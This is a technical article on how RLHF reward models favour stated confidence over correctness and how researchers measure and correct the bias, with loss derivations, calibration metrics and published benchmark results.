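# Debiasing reward models against confidence cues in responses

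## Reward models, stated confidence and calibration

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and estimates, as a single number, how much people would like the response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. RLHF depends heavily on these scores, and many reward models give a higher score to an answer that expresses certainty, whether or not the answer is right.

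Suppose a problem asks how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The right answer is 540 metres, but two responses give 180 and are identical except that one ends with "Confidence: 10" and the other with "Confidence: 2". If either deserves a better score, it is the one marked 2, since its low confidence at least gives the reader a reason to check. A reward model biased towards stated confidence scores the one marked 10 higher. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening to a wrong answer scored by Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, an openly available reward model of about 8 billion parameters, and suggests that the bias helps explain why RLHF-trained models overstate their confidence. More recently, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found a related penalty on answers that express doubt in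 all five reward models tested, most of them near the top of a current leaderboard.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Training starts from preference pairs. For each prompt $x$, developers collect two responses, and a person picks the better one. The pair then consists of the chosen response, $y_c$, and the rejected response, $y_r$. The reward model usually begins as a copy of a fine-tuned language model, but a linear layer replaces the layer that predicts the next word and outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$.

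Something has to connect scores to choices, and the usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring $y_c$ to $y_r$ depends on the two scores like this:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y_c)}{\exp r(x,y_c) + \exp r(x,y_r)} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

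$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the predicted probability of the human choice is 0.88 and the loss on that pair is 0.13. With equal scores the loss is 0.69, and with the chosen response 2 points below it is 2.13. So the badly ordered pairs drive most of the learning. Any feature of the text that helps to put them in order can gain weight in the score, and the loss contains no term that separates correctness from a feature that merely tends to accompany the responses people choose.

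The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither that difference nor the loss, so the training data determine the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) formally defines two reward functions as equivalent if $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$ for some function $f$ of the prompt alone, and shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences.

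A score of 3 on a history question and a score of 1 on a coding question do not show that the history answer is better, so a clean test of confidence bias has to compare responses to the same prompt. One published correction compares a score with an average over other prompts, which relies on the scores having a common zero point. The loss does not guarantee one. Comparing responses to the same prompt cancels any constant added to all of that prompt's scores, but it does not cancel the confidence bias, because two answers to one question can differ in stated confidence.

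### From scores to a trained policy

If the policy simply chased high scores, it would soon produce text unlike anything in the preference data, where the scores mean little. Developers therefore add a cost for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

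where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The standard tool for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses and updates the policy in small steps. In practice the implementer subtracts $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ from each response's score and lets PPO maximise what remains.

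The objective has a known optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. This division cancels any constant added to all the scores for a prompt, so equivalent reward functions lead to the same policy.

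Because of the exponential, a small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose again that two copies of an answer differ only in the last line, and that the reward model gives the copy marked 10 an unearned bonus of 0.1. At the optimum, the bonus raises the odds of "Confidence: 10" against "Confidence: 2" by a factor of $\exp(0.1/\beta)$. Leng and colleagues used initial values of $\beta$ of 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.01 for Llama3-8B, both open models. The factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.05$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. If the starting policy wrote 2 nine times as often as 10 after this answer, the two would become nearly equally likely at $\beta = 0.05$, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the policy would hardly ever write 2 again. Real runs may end before reaching the optimum (theirs made a single pass over 20,480 prompts), so the formula gives the direction and strength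 of the pull but doesn't predict where training stops.

The same formula also works backwards. Solve it for the reward and the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry probability. Rafailov and colleagues used this to avoid training a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), replaces the score in the loss with the log-ratio and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the derivation and notes that the KL constraint remains only through the reference model. A model trained by DPO is thus an implicit reward model, whose score for a response is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under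 the reference model. Researchers can therefore test a DPO model for the confidence bias like any other reward model, as Leng and colleagues do.

### Kinds of confidence cue

A confidence cue is any feature of a response that signals certainty or doubt. The most explicit cues are numerical, such as "Confidence: 8" or "I am 80% sure", and labels such as "high" or "low" serve much the same purpose. Most work on calibration uses numerical cues because they are easy to extract and compare with accuracy. They are less exact than they look, since people often round to multiples of five and read round numbers as approximate.

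Hedges express doubt in words, as in "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540". The word lists in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) include "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" as hedges, and "clearly", "definitely" and "certainly" as boosters, which add force to a claim without adding evidence. The lists come with a rule that discards a match if a negation appears in the three preceding tokens, so "not clearly" doesn't count as a booster. Interpreting these words is harder than matching them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood the word "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. People also hedge to be polite, even when they have no doubt about the facts.

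Readers also infer a level of confidence from responses that contain no confidence markers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people the openings of answers to obscure questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on answers with emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on those with plain openings such as "The answer is" at nearly the same rate. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. At least for these readers, a plain statement therefore counts as a confident one, so a response stripped of confidence cues still conveys a level of confidence.

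Stated confidence is part of the response text and is distinct from token probabilities, which the policy assigns to each next piece of text as it writes. A policy can write "Confidence: 10" after an answer it gave a probability of 0.3. It can also assign a probability near 1 to writing "2" after "Confidence:". The reward model receives only the finished text, so it cannot compare the stated confidence with the policy's probabilities. It has to infer from the question and the answer whether the confidence is deserved, and on hard questions it may be unable to tell.

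### Measuring calibration: ECE and AUC

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are right: of all the answers marked 70%, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

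$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

Lower values are better. A companion measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

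A model can score perfectly on either ECE or AUC and poorly on the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and marks every answer "Confidence: 7". All ten answers fall in one bin, with an average confidence of 0.7 and an accuracy of 0.7, so ECE is zero. But each of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUC is 0.5, and the stated confidence doesn't help a reader decide which three answers to distrust. If the model instead marks its seven right answers 10 and its three wrong ones 9, AUC rises to 1, but ECE worsens to 0.27 because three of the ten answers have a gap of 0.9 between confidence and accuracy.

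Both patterns of failure appear in real results. On SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Leng and colleagues report an ECE of 0.011 for Mistral-7B after one of their corrections, against 0.097 after ordinary PPO. But the corrected model's AUC is also lower, at 0.509 against 0.550. With accuracy at 89%, these results are about what the model would get by giving nearly every answer a confidence score of 9. A run of Llama3-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, shows the opposite extreme. It used an uncorrected reward model and included requests for a confidence score in some training prompts. When the model had to answer without showing its working, accuracy was 0.1046, ECE was 0.8954 and AUC was 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, as they would if the model wrote "Confidence: 10" after every answer. ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a correction has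 worked, and it should be read alongside AUC and accuracy.

### Why a reward model might come to favour confidence

Part of the explanation is in the preference data. Zhou and colleagues searched the datasets behind an older OpenAssistant reward model and found hedges in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), so these data show a dislike of doubt rather than a taste for emphasis. The reward model trained on them gave openings of answers an average score of 4.03 when plain, 0.82 when emphatic and −1.86 when hedged. Tone can also affect how people judge facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), language models wrote answers in assertive and cautious tones, and crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the assertive ones. Ratings of assertiveness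 and overall quality correlated at 0.68, though the study could not establish which caused which. Whether these findings explain the bias in the opening example is conjecture. Leng and colleagues note that reward-model training data generally lack explicit confidence scores, so the models are unlikely to have learned to favour "Confidence: 10" from people choosing it. They may have carried over a dislike of verbal doubt, or learned from ordinary text that high ratings go with good things. Confidence may also have been a partly valid clue in the training data. In tests of 2023 models by Zhou and colleagues, emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. If that is the source of the bias, a correction that removes all sensitivity to confidence also discards some real information.

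### Where a correction can act

Developers can debias a reward model by changing its training data, its scores, or the internal representation from which it computes them. Leng and colleagues propose one method for the data and one for the scores. The first, PPO-M, fine-tunes an existing reward model on copies of a response that differ only in stated confidence, and then runs PPO with the result. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores for stated confidence during PPO. Fein and colleagues change the internal representation. They find a direction in the reward model's activations that encodes hedging, then use null-space projection to remove the component along it before the last layer computes the score.

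Where a correction is made limits where it can be used. A retrained or internally edited reward model keeps its correction wherever it is used, including in best-of-N selection, where a developer samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. PPO-C is a rule that works only inside the PPO loop. DPO doesn't call a separate reward model during training, so there is no score to adjust, and corrections naturally apply to the preference data and the loss computed on them.

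## Measuring the bias and choosing a target

A developer who wants to debias a reward model first has to measure how much its scores depend on confidence cues. The basic method is to change only the confidence expressed in a response and see whether the score changes. Published tests do this with numbers, hedges and labels. Starting with numbers makes sense because that test runs on ordinary preference pairs, while the other two need questions with known answers.

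### The four-mode test

Leng and colleagues built their test from RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model first compares the original pairs, which gives a baseline. It then compares the same pairs with a low confidence score at the end of the chosen response and a high one at the end of the rejected response, so the scores favor the worse response. The last two comparisons are between copies of the same response, one with a high score and one with a low score, first for the chosen response and then for the rejected one.

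Low scores are random integers from 0 to 3, and high scores are random integers from 7 to 10. When the responses include scores, the prompt begins with an instruction to answer and then rate one's confidence from 0 to 10, so that the reward model has some basis for interpreting the number.

The main results cover two models. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B is an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B is a language model trained by DPO and tested as an implicit reward model.

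| Comparison | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs: prefers the chosen response | 2,737 of 2,968 (92%) | 2,240 of 2,985 (75%) |
| Chosen marked low, rejected marked high: prefers the chosen response | 1,198 of 2,952 (41%) | 1,922 of 2,985 (64%) |
| Two copies of the chosen response: prefers the high score | 2,884 of 2,973 (97%) | 1,780 of 2,985 (60%) |
| Two copies of the rejected response: prefers the high score | 2,598 of 2,972 (87%) | 1,755 of 2,977 (59%) |

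(Some totals fall short of 2,985, probably because tied scores count for neither side.)

The comparisons between identical copies are the cleanest evidence of bias, since the two texts differ only in the number. The average of the two percentages measures how strongly a model favours high confidence overall, and the difference between them measures how much that preference depends on the quality of the response. For ArmoRM the average is 92% and the difference is about 10 points, so it favours high confidence almost everywhere and slightly more on better responses. For Tulu the average is 59%, which is a much weaker bias, and the difference is under one point. That is within sampling error, so Tulu's preference shows no sign of tracking quality.

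These percentages show the direction of the bias but not its size. A reward model that always scored the high-confidence copy 0.001 points higher would reach 100%. The reversed pairs give a better sense of size, because the confidence cue has to outweigh a real difference between two responses to change the model's preference. ArmoRM preferred the chosen response in 1,539 fewer pairs than at baseline, a drop of more than half, and Tulu did so in 318 fewer. Part of the drop could come from the added instruction, which the original pairs lack. A control with the instruction and the same confidence score on both responses would show whether it does, and would take only one more pass through the data.

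In an appendix, Leng and colleagues run the test on more reward models, both with and without the instruction. All the models favoured high scores when the instruction was present, though to varying degrees, and the same pattern was weaker without it. A developer should therefore run the test with the prompts the policy will see in training, because the bias may be larger or smaller in one format than in another.

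For a DPO model, the comparison of identical copies has a simple interpretation. Everything before the confidence score is the same in both copies, so it cancels from the difference between their implicit rewards, which leaves

$$r(x,y,h) - r(x,y,l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(h \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x,y)} - \log\frac{\pi(l \mid x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x,y)}\right]$$

where $h$ and $l$ are the high and low scores. The difference is positive exactly when DPO training has raised the odds of writing $h$ rather than $l$ after that response. So the test on Tulu comes close to measuring the policy itself.

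Leng and colleagues also compared the confidence that models stated before and after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Tulu-2-7B's stated confidence varied widely, while Tulu-2-DPO-7B gave mostly high scores. A Llama-3 8B model changed in the same way after PPO. This is consistent with biased rewards making policies overconfident, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reward model from the rest of that training.

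### The ordering test

Most answers don't end with a confidence score, so a developer should also test verbal cues. Fein and colleagues compare a plain answer, "The answer is 540", with a hedged version, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540". They do this for right and wrong answers, and say that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four responses like this:

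$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

$C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ marks an added expression of uncertainty. The middle inequality is an ordinary test of accuracy, because both answers carry the same hedge. The outer two test the response to hedging, which should slightly lower the score of a correct answer and raise the score of an incorrect one. Together, the inequalities require a hedged correct answer to score at least as well as an unhedged incorrect one. This comparison matters most in practice, because a reward model that fails it rewards the policy for being wrong without hedging.

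The test covers five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on Llama with 8 billion parameters and two built on Qwen with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The other two are an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa. The questions come from four datasets: GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school maths set; MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks; and PlausibleQA, factual questions with plausible wrong answers.

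Adding the hedge to the right answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The loss was largest for the smallest Skywork model, at 30.6 points, and smallest for DeBERTa, at 9.4. DeBERTa's small loss is weak evidence that it resists the bias, because it chose at about chance even without the hedge. It preferred the hedged right answer to the plain wrong one about 40% of the time, averaged over the four datasets, so its accuracy without the hedge must have been about 50%.

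The bias is severe on maths. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench2 leaderboard when the study came out, scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one in 73.5% of GSM8K-MC comparisons. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher only 0.7% of the time. Some penalty for hedging may be reasonable, since a person who hedges on simple arithmetic has often made a mistake, but that can't justify scoring a visibly wrong number above a right one.

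The size of the penalty also depends on the questions. Fein and colleagues report that all five models significantly prefer plain wrong answers to hedged ones, but the one clear exception in their breakdown by dataset is the Allen Institute model on PlausibleQA. It preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time there, against 5.6% on GSM8K-MC. A developer who tested it only on factual questions like those in PlausibleQA would conclude that it handled doubt well.

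The study also divides the questions by whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly, which shows whether the penalty for hedging shrinks when the model can't identify the right answer. On GSM8K-MC it mostly doesn't. The four newer models preferred the unhedged version of the right answer at least 99% of the time in both groups. On PlausibleQA, the Allen Institute model preferred the unhedged version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. So at least one reward model already responds to hedging in a useful, conditional way on one kind of question, and a crude correction could destroy that.

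### The suffix test

Fein and colleagues also test explicit labels. They add "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to an answer and record which version the reward model scores highest. They also record whether the model picks the right answer when there are no labels. They compute the Spearman correlation between the top-scoring label and whether the model picked the right answer. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that the top-scoring label tends to be higher on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong.

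Before any correction, the correlations ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The table sets them beside the hedging results.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer has a hedge | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong one, GSM8K-MC | Same comparison, PlausibleQA | Suffix correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 26.5% | 66.8% | 0.350 |
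| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 35.1% | 77.7% | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 47.1% | 62.8% | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 25.4% | 24.4% | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 32.0% | 40.1% | 0.001 |

Skywork-Llama-8B has the best correlation but the second-largest penalty on hedging. A reward model can therefore respond fairly sensibly to labels but badly to the same doubt expressed in words, so a developer has to test both.

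Like AUC, the correlation ignores how high the labels are overall. It measures only whether the preferred label varies with correctness. Suppose a reward model prefers "high" on every question it gets right and on 80% of those it gets wrong, with "medium" on the rest. The correlation is positive, but the model is clearly biased towards confidence. If a model prefers "high" every time, the correlation is undefined because the label never varies. It helps to also report how often the model prefers each label.

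The test also doesn't fully match its stated ideal, which is that a reward model should prefer high confidence if and only if the answer is correct. As Fein and colleagues describe the procedure, they attach the confidence labels to the correct answer to each question, even when the reward model would have picked another answer. A model that met the ideal would therefore prefer "high" every time and earn no credit. The correlation is closer to a measure of whether the preferred confidence tracks the reward model's own ability. That is useful, but it doesn't replace a comparison of high and low confidence on wrong answers.

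### A reward for confidence or a penalty on doubt

The verbal evidence suggests a narrower bias than a general preference for confidence. When Zhou and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model in 2024, it scored emphatic openings about 3.2 points below plain ones, and hedged openings about 5.9 points below plain ones. A reward model that simply preferred certainty should have scored "I'm certain it's" above "It's".

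A policy trained on such scores would learn to drop both kinds of marker and state its answers flatly, as deployed models of that period mostly did. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. Only about 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt when the prompt didn't encourage it. The share rose to 65% when prompts explicitly asked for such expressions, so the models could express uncertainty but usually didn't. This pattern is consistent with a penalty on both kinds of marker, though the experiment does not isolate the reward model as the cause.

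Readers rely on plain statements about as much as on emphatic ones, so a policy can be overconfident without using words like "definitely". A developer who only counts such words might miss this. A better check is whether the policy ever hedges when it is likely to be wrong.

We don't yet know whether newer reward models also penalize emphasis. The ordering test by Fein and colleagues confirms the penalty on doubt, but it has no emphatic condition, so it doesn't test the other half of the 2024 finding. The four-mode test compares high confidence scores only with low ones, not with responses that have no score, so it can't show whether "Confidence: 9" gains reward or "Confidence: 2" loses it. Adding an unmarked copy to each comparison would answer both questions.

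### Artefacts that can look like bias

Reward models rarely see confidence scores in training, and the tests put these scores in odd places. In one example from the appendix by Leng and colleagues, a short guide to cleaning and waxing a car ends with "Confidence: 2". It is hard to say what this means or what reward the response deserves. A reward model might penalize the response because the ending is strange, and a low confidence score after fluent advice may be stranger than a high one. PPO would still exploit the resulting preference for high confidence scores if the policy wrote such endings, but the benchmark result might not predict how the reward model treats answers from a policy that has reasons for its confidence. A more relevant test takes a sample of the policy's own answers and replaces the stated confidence scores with other values.

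Fein and colleagues used words instead of a scale from 0 to 10 because some of their models favoured specific points on such scales. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus to the number 10 and otherwise ignores confidence. In the four-mode test, the quarter of high-confidence copies that end in 10 would always win, and the rest would win half the time. The model would therefore prefer high confidence in 62.5% of comparisons, slightly more than Tulu did. ArmoRM's 97% is far too high to be explained this way. To distinguish a general bias towards high confidence from a preference for one number, a developer can score the same response with every number from 0 to 10. A general bias makes the scores rise steadily, while a preference for one number produces a spike.

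The ordering test uses a single hedge, which always comes first and makes the answer several words longer. The score might fall because of the extra words or the delay before the answer rather than the doubt. An opening of similar length that expresses no doubt, such as "Having read the question carefully, I can say that the answer is", would be a useful control. Testing several hedges would also show whether the penalty grows with the amount of doubt.

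Finally, a chosen response in a preference dataset may be clearer or more polite than the rejected one but only equally accurate. In that case, there is no reason for it to express more confidence. The four-mode test is therefore good evidence of a general preference for high confidence scores, but weaker evidence about whether a reward model matches confidence to accuracy. Questions with known answers test this better.

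### The neutral and conditional targets

Whether a test result is good or bad depends on the target. Under the neutral target, an answer should get the same reward however confidently it is stated. Under the conditional target, stated confidence should raise the reward of good answers and lower that of bad ones. The desired result differs between the two targets on nearly every test.

| Test | Neutral target | Conditional target |
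|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | Accuracy unchanged | Accuracy unchanged |
| Chosen marked low, rejected marked high | Same choices as without the scores | Chosen response still wins |
| Two copies of the chosen response | Equal rewards | High confidence wins |
| Two copies of the rejected response | Equal rewards | Low confidence wins |
| Plain and hedged answers | Hedging changes nothing, and right answers beat wrong ones | $C > C{+}U > I{+}U > I$ |
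| Low, medium and high labels | No preferred label, so no correlation | Clear positive correlation |

The ranking proposed by Fein and colleagues is compatible with either target, because "at least as high" includes a tie. But they measure how often a reward model scores a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one, and they treat a higher rate as better. A nearly neutral reward model would score around 50% and look mediocre, so a developer who wants neutrality should ignore that part of the scoring.

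Win rates are a poor measure of neutrality because even a tiny difference in reward, if consistent, wins every comparison. The effect on the policy depends on the size of the difference relative to the KL penalty. A developer must keep the bonus for high confidence below $\beta \ln 2$ to prevent it from doubling the odds that the optimal policy expresses high confidence. This limit is about 0.035 at $\beta = 0.05$ and 0.007 at $\beta = 0.01$. Both values are small compared with the average gap between chosen and rejected responses on RewardBench2, which was 10.68 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 2.81 for the Allen Institute model. A confidence effect that looks negligible on either scale could therefore still change the policy substantially. Because the scales differ, raw bonuses are comparable between reward models only after dividing them by something like this gap.

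Suppose a developer does achieve neutrality. Write a response as an answer $y$ followed by a stated confidence $c$. The reward is then $r(x,y)$ whatever $c$ is, and the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi^*(y,c \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x,y)$$

The reward changes which answers the policy gives. It leaves the last factor alone, so after any particular answer the policy states each level of confidence exactly as often as the starting model did. This is why a neutral reward removes the push towards overconfidence and gives no incentive to calibrate. (In a real run the policy's parameters affect both the answer and the confidence, so some drift is possible even under a neutral reward.)

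How much that matters depends on the starting model. Before any PPO, the Llama3-8B model that Leng and colleagues used had an accuracy of 12% and an ECE of 0.86 on GSM8K when it answered without showing its working. A perfectly neutral reward would leave its near-certain confidence unchanged, and ECE would improve only to the extent that its answers became more accurate.

The conditional target does provide an incentive, but its usual statement gives only the direction of the reward, and direction is not enough for calibration. Let confidence run from 0 to 1, and let $p$ be the probability that an answer is right. Suppose the reward adds $c$ for a right answer and subtracts $c$ for a wrong one. The expected bonus is

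$$p\,c - (1-p)\,c = (2p-1)\,c$$

When $p$ is 0.7, this is largest at $c = 1$, and when $p$ is 0.4, it is largest at $c = 0$. The policy does best by going to one extreme or the other, and the KL penalty only softens this. If the reward instead subtracts the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts, the penalty is $(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one. The expected penalty is then smallest at $c = p$, so a policy with a 70% chance of being right should say 70%.

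Both rewards satisfy the conditional target and would pass every test in the table, but only the second makes honest confidence the best strategy. Passing every test therefore doesn't show that the trained policy will be calibrated, and a developer still has to measure ECE and AUC on the policy's own answers.

Another weakness of the conditional target is that it relies on the reward model to identify good answers. Skywork-Qwen-8B's accuracy on plain answers was about 76%, calculated by adding the 23.1 points it lost to hedging back to its average score with the hedge, so it favoured the wrong answer in roughly a quarter of comparisons. If a correction uses the reward model's judgement to decide where confidence is deserved, it will encourage confidence in some of those wrong answers. The errors are likely to fall on hard questions, where readers most need a warning. A neutral reward still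 favours the wrong answer in these cases, but it doesn't also reward the policy for sounding sure of it.

Modest evidence suggests that leftover overconfidence is a worse failure than too much hedging. Zhou and colleagues ran a 50-round trivia game in which people decided whether to rely on an AI system's answer or look it up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. In one version the system gave five emphatic wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and in another it gave five hedged right ones. Scores fell during those rounds in both versions, but after the emphatic errors they stayed lower in the remaining 30 rounds, even though the system's confidence was by then a reliable guide. The evidence is limited because the study recruited 25 people for each version and asked only about capital cities.

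That is a reason not to stop at neutrality when the starting model is already overconfident and people will read its stated confidence. Neutrality is the safer choice when the reward model is inaccurate on the task, or when a separate training stage will handle calibration. Leng and colleagues aim for the conditional target. Their preference data don't record whether each answer is correct, so they use the labels "chosen" and "rejected" as a substitute.

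## Retraining on pairs that differ only in stated confidence

Leng and colleagues prepare the reward model for PPO-M by taking one that already ranks responses well and fine-tuning it on confidence-contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two copies of one response with different confidence scores. Copies of a chosen response teach the model to score high confidence above low, and copies of a rejected response teach the reverse. Using the chosen and rejected labels in place of correctness makes the method easy to apply to existing preference data, but also causes some of its weaknesses.

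### Building the pairs

Suppose a preference dataset contains the sprint problem, with a chosen response that reaches 540 metres and a rejected response that reaches 180. The developer puts the confidence-query prompt, the same instruction as in the four-mode test, in front of the question. Each response then gets two endings, one with a random high score (7 to 10) and one with a random low score (0 to 3). The four versions might be:

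- 540 metres, "Confidence: 9"
- 540 metres, "Confidence: 1"
- 180 metres, "Confidence: 8"
- 180 metres, "Confidence: 3"

The reward model should learn to give the answer 540 a higher score when its stated confidence is 9 than when it is 1, and the answer 180 a higher score when its stated confidence is 3 than when it is 8.

For Llama3-8B, Leng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture, the reward model from the opening sprint example. For Mistral-7B, they first trained their own reward model on about 80,000 public preference pairs from Skywork.

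The retraining pairs come from twelve public datasets covering general chat, maths, code and safety. Leng and colleagues dropped conversations with more than one turn, which don't suit a single confidence score, and anything longer than 8,192 tokens. Eight of the datasets give each response a numerical score. From these, they kept only pairs with a large enough gap between the chosen and rejected scores, which they call the preference strength. They set each dataset's threshold to keep about 2,500 pairs. The thresholds range from 1 in a maths dataset and a chat dataset to 50 in SHP, presumably because the scoring scales differ. The other four datasets have no scores, so they drew 2,500 pairs from each at random.

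This gives roughly 30,000 pairs. Fine-tuning used the Adam optimiser and batches of 256, with one pass over the data at a learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$ for the Llama model and two passes at $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the Mistral model. If a batch contains 256 pairs, one pass takes only about 120 updates, but the updates are not especially small. The Mistral learning rate is two and a half times the one Leng and colleagues originally used to train that reward model.

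### When a rejected answer is right

A rejected response may be just as correct as the chosen one. In the maths dataset, Leng and colleagues noticed that pairs with a preference strength below 1 often contain two solutions that reach the same answer by different reasoning, so they filter on preference strength. Suppose both solutions to the sprint problem reach 540 and the chosen one is only tidier. Without the filter, retraining would teach the reward model that the tidy solution deserves a 9 and the untidy one a 2, although both are right.

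The filter only partly solves the problem. It can't be applied to the four datasets without scores, which include a second set of maths problems and a safety dataset in which a rejected response may be accurate but harmful. Even a large difference in scores doesn't prove that the lower-scoring response contains an error, since a curt correct answer can score far below a thorough one. And if both responses are wrong, retraining still teaches the model to reward high confidence on the better one.

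The prompt's wording softens this a little because it covers confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, so a low score on a correct but unhelpful answer is not strictly a mistake. But ECE and AUC compare confidence with accuracy alone, so a policy would get no credit for learning to doubt its unhelpful answers.

Filtering also has a drawback, because it leaves only the pairs in which one response is much better than the other. A policy in the middle of PPO produces many answers that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the retrained reward model has to extrapolate to them.

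### The loss

Leng and colleagues call the objective the calibrated reward-modelling loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_c,h_c)-r(\hat x,y_c,l_c)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_r,l_r)-r(\hat x,y_r,h_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat x$ is the question preceded by the confidence-query prompt, $h$ is a high confidence score, and $l$ is a low one. The subscripts show whether the score follows the chosen or the rejected response. Both terms have the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, but each compares two copies of one response with different scores instead of two different responses. The $y_c$ term is small when the chosen response gets a higher reward with a high score than with a low one, and the $y_r$ term is small when the rejected response gets a higher reward with a low score.

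Every comparison pairs a score of at least 7 with a score of at most 3. No pair compares 7 with 10, and the scores 4, 5 and 6 never appear. So if the reward model already favored 10 over 8, retraining does not directly correct that preference. A policy that has a 70% chance of being right needs the reward model to distinguish between scores like these.

### The ranking has to come from earlier training

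The loss never compares the solution that reaches 540 with the one that reaches 180. If the reward model added 5 points to every version of the wrong solution, the loss would stay the same, because both copies would gain the same 5 points. In general, adding any function $f(\hat x, y)$ of the question and response to the reward leaves the loss unchanged. The model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones must therefore come from its earlier training and survive the fine-tuning.

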